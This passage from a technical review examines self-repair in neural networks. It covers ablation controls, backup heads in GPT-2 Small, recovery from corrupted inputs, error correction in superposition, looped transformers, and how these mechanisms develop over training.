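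A more systematic check is to compare an ablation with a random disturbance of the same size. Kousar and Zia (2026) did this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, using an image classifier that combines attention and Mamba blocks. Mean ablation replaces a block's output $x$ with its average $\bar x$, which adds the vector $\bar x - x$ to the stream. Their control adds the same vector with its coordinates shuffled. The shuffled vector has the same length and enters at the same place, but it no longer matches what the block computed.

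On 50,000 images, removing a single block from the smallest MambaVision model lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The control, a shuffled disturbance, lowered it by almost exactly as much. The average difference was very likely smaller than 0.05 points, so the damage mostly reflected how sensitive the network was to disturbance at that position. This kind of control can detect when a block's content matters, because in two attention-only image classifiers, removing a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the control in one and 1.0 in the other.

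Removing several blocks together gave a different result. Removing all six Mamba blocks did 3.7 times as much damage as the sum from removing each one alone, and for the six attention blocks the ratio was 7.0. Kousar and Zia then disturbed the same groups with shuffled vectors, using the same shuffle for every block in a stage so that the disturbances still lined up with one another. The ratios were then 1.6 for the Mamba blocks and 2.5 for the attention blocks. Most of the extra damage therefore depended on what the blocks had computed, which fits with blocks compensating for one another.

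The controls also weaken the inference, used for language models, that a joint loss larger than the sum of the separate losses is usually a sign of compensation. Random disturbances produced this excess too. For neighbouring pairs of blocks, they reproduced most of it, and only one of the four strongest pairs compounded significantly more than its control. This may be partly because accuracy changes only when an image's top prediction flips, so two disturbances that cause no error separately can cause one together. The excess joint loss in GPT-2 Small is somewhat more trustworthy because the logit difference has no such threshold, but none of the work discussed here compares it with shuffled disturbances.

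These controls measure damage but do not track what each later block writes, so they cannot show whether a block responded to the removal. They also come from image models. In the closest equivalent test on a language model, Gong and colleagues ablated other sets of heads instead of the name movers, and the same backup heads did not appear.

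## Why would training produce layers that correct earlier ones?

Ordinary training never deletes a head and then scores the model's predictions without it. Dropout is similar, but McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout. If later layers have learned to correct earlier ones, they must have learned to do so from errors that occur in ordinary runs. Alternatively, they may have learned something else, and repair after an ablation is a side effect.

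### Components that sometimes fail

Early components fail on some inputs even when nothing is ablated. A head that copies names, for example, will find the right name in some texts and miss it in others. A later layer that adds more of the name's signal when it is missing lowers the loss, so training can produce such a layer. If we ablate the early head, the residual stream may resemble what it is when the head fails by itself, in which case the later layer responds in the same way.

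Whether this leads to repair depends on why the early component's output varies. Suppose the correct token should have a logit of $T$, the early component supplies $c$, and a later layer adds $a + bc$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants. If we compare only inputs that give the later layer the same other evidence, the slope that minimises the average squared error is

$$b = \frac{\text{Cov}(T,c)}{\text{Var}(c)} - 1 .$$

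Suppose $T$ is always 10, and the component's output $c$ is 4 when it works and 0 when it fails. Because $T$ is constant, its covariance with $c$ is zero, so the best slope is −1. The later layer then adds 6 when the component works and 10 when it fails. If an ablation sets $c$ to 0, the later layer adds 10 and repairs the damage completely.

Now suppose $T$ is 10 on some inputs and 4 on others, and the component always supplies half of it. The component's output is evidence for $T$, and the best slope is +1. Ablating the component when $T$ is 10 removes its own 5 and also the 5 that the later layer would have added, so the logit falls to zero. Natural variation therefore favours repair only if the covariance of the component's output with $T$ is smaller than the variance of that output, so the component must fail often enough for reasons unrelated to the answer.

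Next-token training puts most weight on tokens the model predicts poorly. If the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's logit is $-(1-p)$, which is 50 times as steep at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.99. Later layers therefore get most of their training signal from text that the rest of the model handles badly.

But a later layer could lower the loss on those texts without responding to what is missing. Suppose the copying head tends to fail on long passages. A later head that copies names in every long passage may lower the loss as much as one that responds to the absence of the name. If we ablate the first head on a short passage, only a head that responds to the absence will compensate. Ordinary training may do little to favor one over the other.

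### Evidence from name copying

The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small copy names on ordinary text even when nothing is ablated, as we would expect if they compensate for natural failures. In the intact model, they matter little to the task with Mary and John. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the damage from removing each one alone, the ranking distinguished the eight backups from other heads with a ROC-AUC of only 0.60, not far above chance. Training probably kept these heads because they help on other texts.

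The argument also predicts no backup for a head that works on every text, because later layers never receive a stream in which it has failed. This fits Rushing and Nanda's anecdotal report that previous-token heads do not seem to undergo self-repair. The evidence on induction heads is mixed.

The main gap in the argument is that none of the work discussed here compares natural failures with ablations. One could collect sentences on which the name movers write little even though a name is needed, and check whether the same backups respond by the same amount as they do under ablation. Ablating all three name movers may also put the model in a state that no text would produce. The three heads would probably fail together mainly when the evidence they share is missing, and then the backups would lack it too.

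In *Copy Suppression* (2023), the paper that described the suppressing head L10H7, McDougall and colleagues changed the part of the self-repairing heads' input that lies along the correct name's output direction. This accounted for only part of the backup effect, so the heads must also respond to something other than the missing prediction. They may have learned to use any signal that usually accompanies a failure.

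### Repair as a side effect

Rushing and Nanda allow that self-repair may be a by-product of mechanisms that serve other purposes. Suppression heads are a likely example. According to *Copy Suppression*, two heads that suppress the correct name, L10H7 and L11H10, account for 39 per cent of the self-repair after the three name movers are ablated. The paper describes the backup heads as using a different mechanism. So a large part of the repair in the best-studied circuit comes from heads that training could have produced solely to suppress predictions.

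The purpose is easier to see in the Pythia models, where Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that copy-suppression heads in the circuits for the same task were helpful. Both names already had high scores in the stream that reached these heads, and the heads lowered the score of the name repeated more often, which is the wrong answer. So the heads corrected an earlier excess even though nothing had been ablated. A layer can therefore learn from natural variation to trim predictions that are too strong as well as to supply missing ones. If we ablate the head that made the strong prediction, the later head trims less, which we measure as repair.

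### Recovery from damaged inputs

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied the effect of damaging a model's input while leaving the model intact. They trained two small transformers without MLP layers, one with 4 layers and one with 10, on sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Each number was a single token, and they shuffled the tokens' indices so that the models had to learn the order of the numbers from context. The training sequences contained no errors.

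At test time they corrupted between 10 and 90 per cent of the numbers, replacing them with zeros or with other numbers, and asked for the next number in the original sequence. With 10 per cent of the numbers set to zero, the 10-layer model was right 94.9 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 67.0 per cent when 30 per cent of the numbers were corrupted, and to 22.6 per cent when 50 per cent were.

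The models could do this without restoring the corrupted numbers. Garg and Beck never corrupted the last number, and in a sequence with a constant step the answer is the last number plus the step. The step is the difference between any two intact neighbours. In a sequence of 100 numbers with 30 per cent corrupted, about 48 pairs of neighbours are intact, so a head that combines evidence from many pairs could find the step despite the corrupted ones.

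Garg and Beck traced the damage by running the corrupted sequence and, at one layer, replacing the activations at some positions with those from a clean run. They measured how much this changed the correct answer's logit. In the first layer, the effect per position was about 20 times as large at corrupted positions as at intact ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, the intact positions had the larger effect, and near the final layer almost all of the effect was at the position of the prediction. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift on questions with misspelled or replaced words.

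Garg and Beck describe this as a two-phase process of repair. However, damage that no layer repaired would follow the same route, because attention carries information from corrupted positions to intact ones, and after the last layer only the final position can affect the prediction. The measure also doesn't show whether the logit rose or fell.

When the 10-layer model answered correctly, the residual stream at the final position had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the clean stream throughout the model. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. So in the successful runs, most of the damage seems never to have reached the final position, and we see no large deviation there that later layers then remove.

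They also combined damaged inputs with ablated heads. At one layer at a time, they made some or all of the eight heads attend equally to every earlier position. The results below are averages over the ten layers:

| Share of numbers set to zero | Accuracy with all heads intact | Accuracy with one layer's eight heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 22.5% |

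Recovery evidently does not depend on the attention patterns of any one layer, though accuracy alone cannot separate tolerance from compensation.

Garg and Beck trained the small models with a dropout rate of 0.1, so these models did not quite learn from clean data alone. The pretrained models had presumably met misspellings and other errors in their training text. Garg and Beck treat damaged inputs and ablations as related but distinct problems. A damaged input gives some components bad evidence but leaves them all working, while an ablation breaks the computation and leaves the evidence in place. To connect the two, one could find a head that stops contributing on damaged inputs, ablate it on clean inputs, and see whether the same later heads respond.

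Natural variation in clean text may teach a model some correction, but Garg and Beck's 10-layer model learned far more when trained directly on corrupted inputs. After training it on clean data, they trained it further to predict the clean sequence from inputs with half their numbers set to zero. The model could previously answer half the questions correctly with up to 40 per cent corruption, and afterwards it could do so with up to 90 per cent. Its accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed, though training on inputs with 90 per cent corruption cut that accuracy to 60 per cent.

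### Computing with more features than dimensions

A separate argument for correction does not involve failed components at all. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, considered networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. Each feature has its own direction $\phi_k$, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. If $f_k$ is 1 when feature $k$ is present and 0 when it is absent, and the directions have length 1, reading the activation along $\phi_k$ gives

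$$f_k + \sum_{j\neq k} (\phi_k\cdot\phi_j)\,f_j .$$

The directions cannot all be perpendicular, so the sum on the right, called interference, is usually not zero. If five other features are present and each overlaps with feature $k$ by 0.04, the reading is off by 0.2.

A single layer can tolerate small errors of this kind, but they may grow exponentially over many layers. An interference of 0.02 that tripled at each layer would reach 0.54 after three layers, and a reading could no longer distinguish a present feature from an absent one. Hänni and colleagues prove that an MLP layer can take in features with small interference and output the same features with much less. They place such a layer after each computing layer to construct deep networks of width $d$ that work with about $d^{1.5}$ features, ignoring logarithmic factors.

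The basic idea is to push each reading back towards 0 or 1. A simple function that does this is

$$g(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(2x-\tfrac12\big) - \text{ReLU}\big(2x-\tfrac32\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns anything below 0.25 into 0 and anything between 0.75 and 1.25 into 1. This version needs two neurons per feature, whereas Hänni and colleagues' construction manages with fewer neurons than features.

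Correction of this kind would repair an ablation very differently from a layer that closes part of a gap. Suppose a feature has a value of 1 in the clean run and an ablation lowers it:

| Value after the ablation | After one layer that removes interference | After one layer that closes 30% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

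The layer that removes interference fully repairs a small loss of a feature but makes a large loss worse. If the feature is gone entirely, the layer restores nothing, because an absent feature is also a valid state. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small respond most when the name movers' output is completely gone, so interference removal is a poor explanation for those heads. It could still explain why models tolerate small disturbances.

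Hänni and colleagues show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. They prove that randomly initialised layers can already compute many features in superposition, but this does not cover the correction layers. Their networks also have only fully connected layers, and the features are sparse and either present or absent. They regard the activation plateaus in GPT-2 as weak evidence for error correction, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found a small effect in the predicted direction in their perturbation test.

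### Models that reuse their layers

An ordinary layer runs once, always at the same depth, so it can learn to add a fixed amount. A layer that runs several times receives both rough and nearly finished predictions, so we might expect it to adjust its output to how finished the prediction is. Dehghani and colleagues' Universal Transformer and later looped transformers repeat their layers at each position, and the recurrent-depth model of Geiping and colleagues (2025) repeats a shared block. If iterative inference explains self-repair, these models should repair themselves more than ordinary transformers do.

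Reusing a layer does not guarantee that later passes will correct earlier ones. If a layer always runs four times and the target logit is 10, it can add 2.5 on each pass whatever the current logit is. Skipping one pass then leaves the logit at 7.5, with no repair. But if the model also has to be right after five passes, fixed increments would overshoot to 12.5, so the update has to shrink to zero as the logit reaches its target. Varying the number of passes is therefore what pushes the layer to close the remaining gap.

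Reuse also makes the clean run more informative. Let $x_k$ be the state after $k$ passes and $u_k = F(x_k)$ the next update. The same function produces every update, so for small updates

$$u_{k+1} = F(x_k+u_k) \approx (I+J)\,u_k .$$

A layer turns a small deviation $\delta$ into $(I+J)\delta$, the same rule that relates each update to the next in a loop. If the updates shrink from one pass to the next, the layer will also shrink a deviation in the same direction. We cannot infer this in an ordinary model, because a different layer produces each update. Skipping a pass is also simple to study in a pure loop, because it has the same effect as stopping one pass early.

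Convergence in a looped model is therefore evidence for claim (c), that a layer's update depends on the remaining error, at least in the directions of the updates. Aviss (2026), in *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, notes that Geiping and colleagues' approach can detect convergence from the KL divergence between output distributions. This test is useful only if the outputs settle. Even then, a model can settle on a wrong answer, and it may still enlarge deviations in other directions.

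Aviss adapted an ordinary 27-billion-parameter model so that it could run its whole stack of layers up to four times for each token. Each layer stores its last output and mixes a learned share of it, about 3 per cent, into its next computation. Extra passes did not always improve the answer and could make a correct one wrong. Such an answer was not a stable endpoint, contrary to what steady refinement would predict. A probe on the model's state at the first generated token could predict whether the eventual answer would stay correct under extra passes.

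The adapted model scored 61.1 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, about 15 points above a model with matching fine-tuning. But an oracle chose the best number of passes for each question, so this is an upper bound. Choosing the best of four answers would raise the score even if extra passes made answers worse as often as better.

An earlier version added the stored states to a frozen Llama 3.1 8B and needed several passes per token to produce coherent text. The repeated passes may have let the model recover from the disturbance caused by the added states. However, each pass in both versions starts again from the token's embedding, so neither model refines a single residual stream as the hypothesis describes. A direct test would perturb the state after one pass of a looped model and measure how much of the perturbation remains after each further pass.

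### Self-repair across training checkpoints

If training causes later layers to correct earlier ones, self-repair should appear at some point during training. A limited search found no study that measures self-repair at successive checkpoints, though one may exist. Related work has tracked the heads involved and the models' sensitivity to disturbance over training.

Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits in Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. Name-mover heads emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, at about the time the models learned the name task. Copy-suppression heads appeared over the same period, but how quickly and strongly they developed varied. The heads needed for the kind of repair seen in GPT-2 Small therefore develop early in training.

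Some heads also changed roles, performing a function at one point in training and later performing it weakly or not at all, while the model's performance on the task held up. This shows that a model can replace a head over the course of training, when all its weights can change. It also suggests another source of variation, because later layers have to keep working as the heads before them change. But those layers can adjust their own weights as this happens, so they need not learn to compensate within a single forward pass.

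Sensitivity to disturbance also changes during training. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* reports that the boundaries between stable regions sharpened, and that this levelled off earlier in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in a 7-billion-parameter one. Sharper boundaries could accompany better error correction, but the study did not remove any components to test this.

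Measuring self-repair at each checkpoint could help distinguish between the explanations. Normalisation can repair a head as soon as the head has a direct effect and the rest of the model already favours the same token. A learned response to the head's failures should come later, since there is nothing to compensate for until the head starts working. The public Pythia checkpoints may be too far apart to show this delay. After the first thousand training steps, they are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so only three fall within the period when the name movers emerge.
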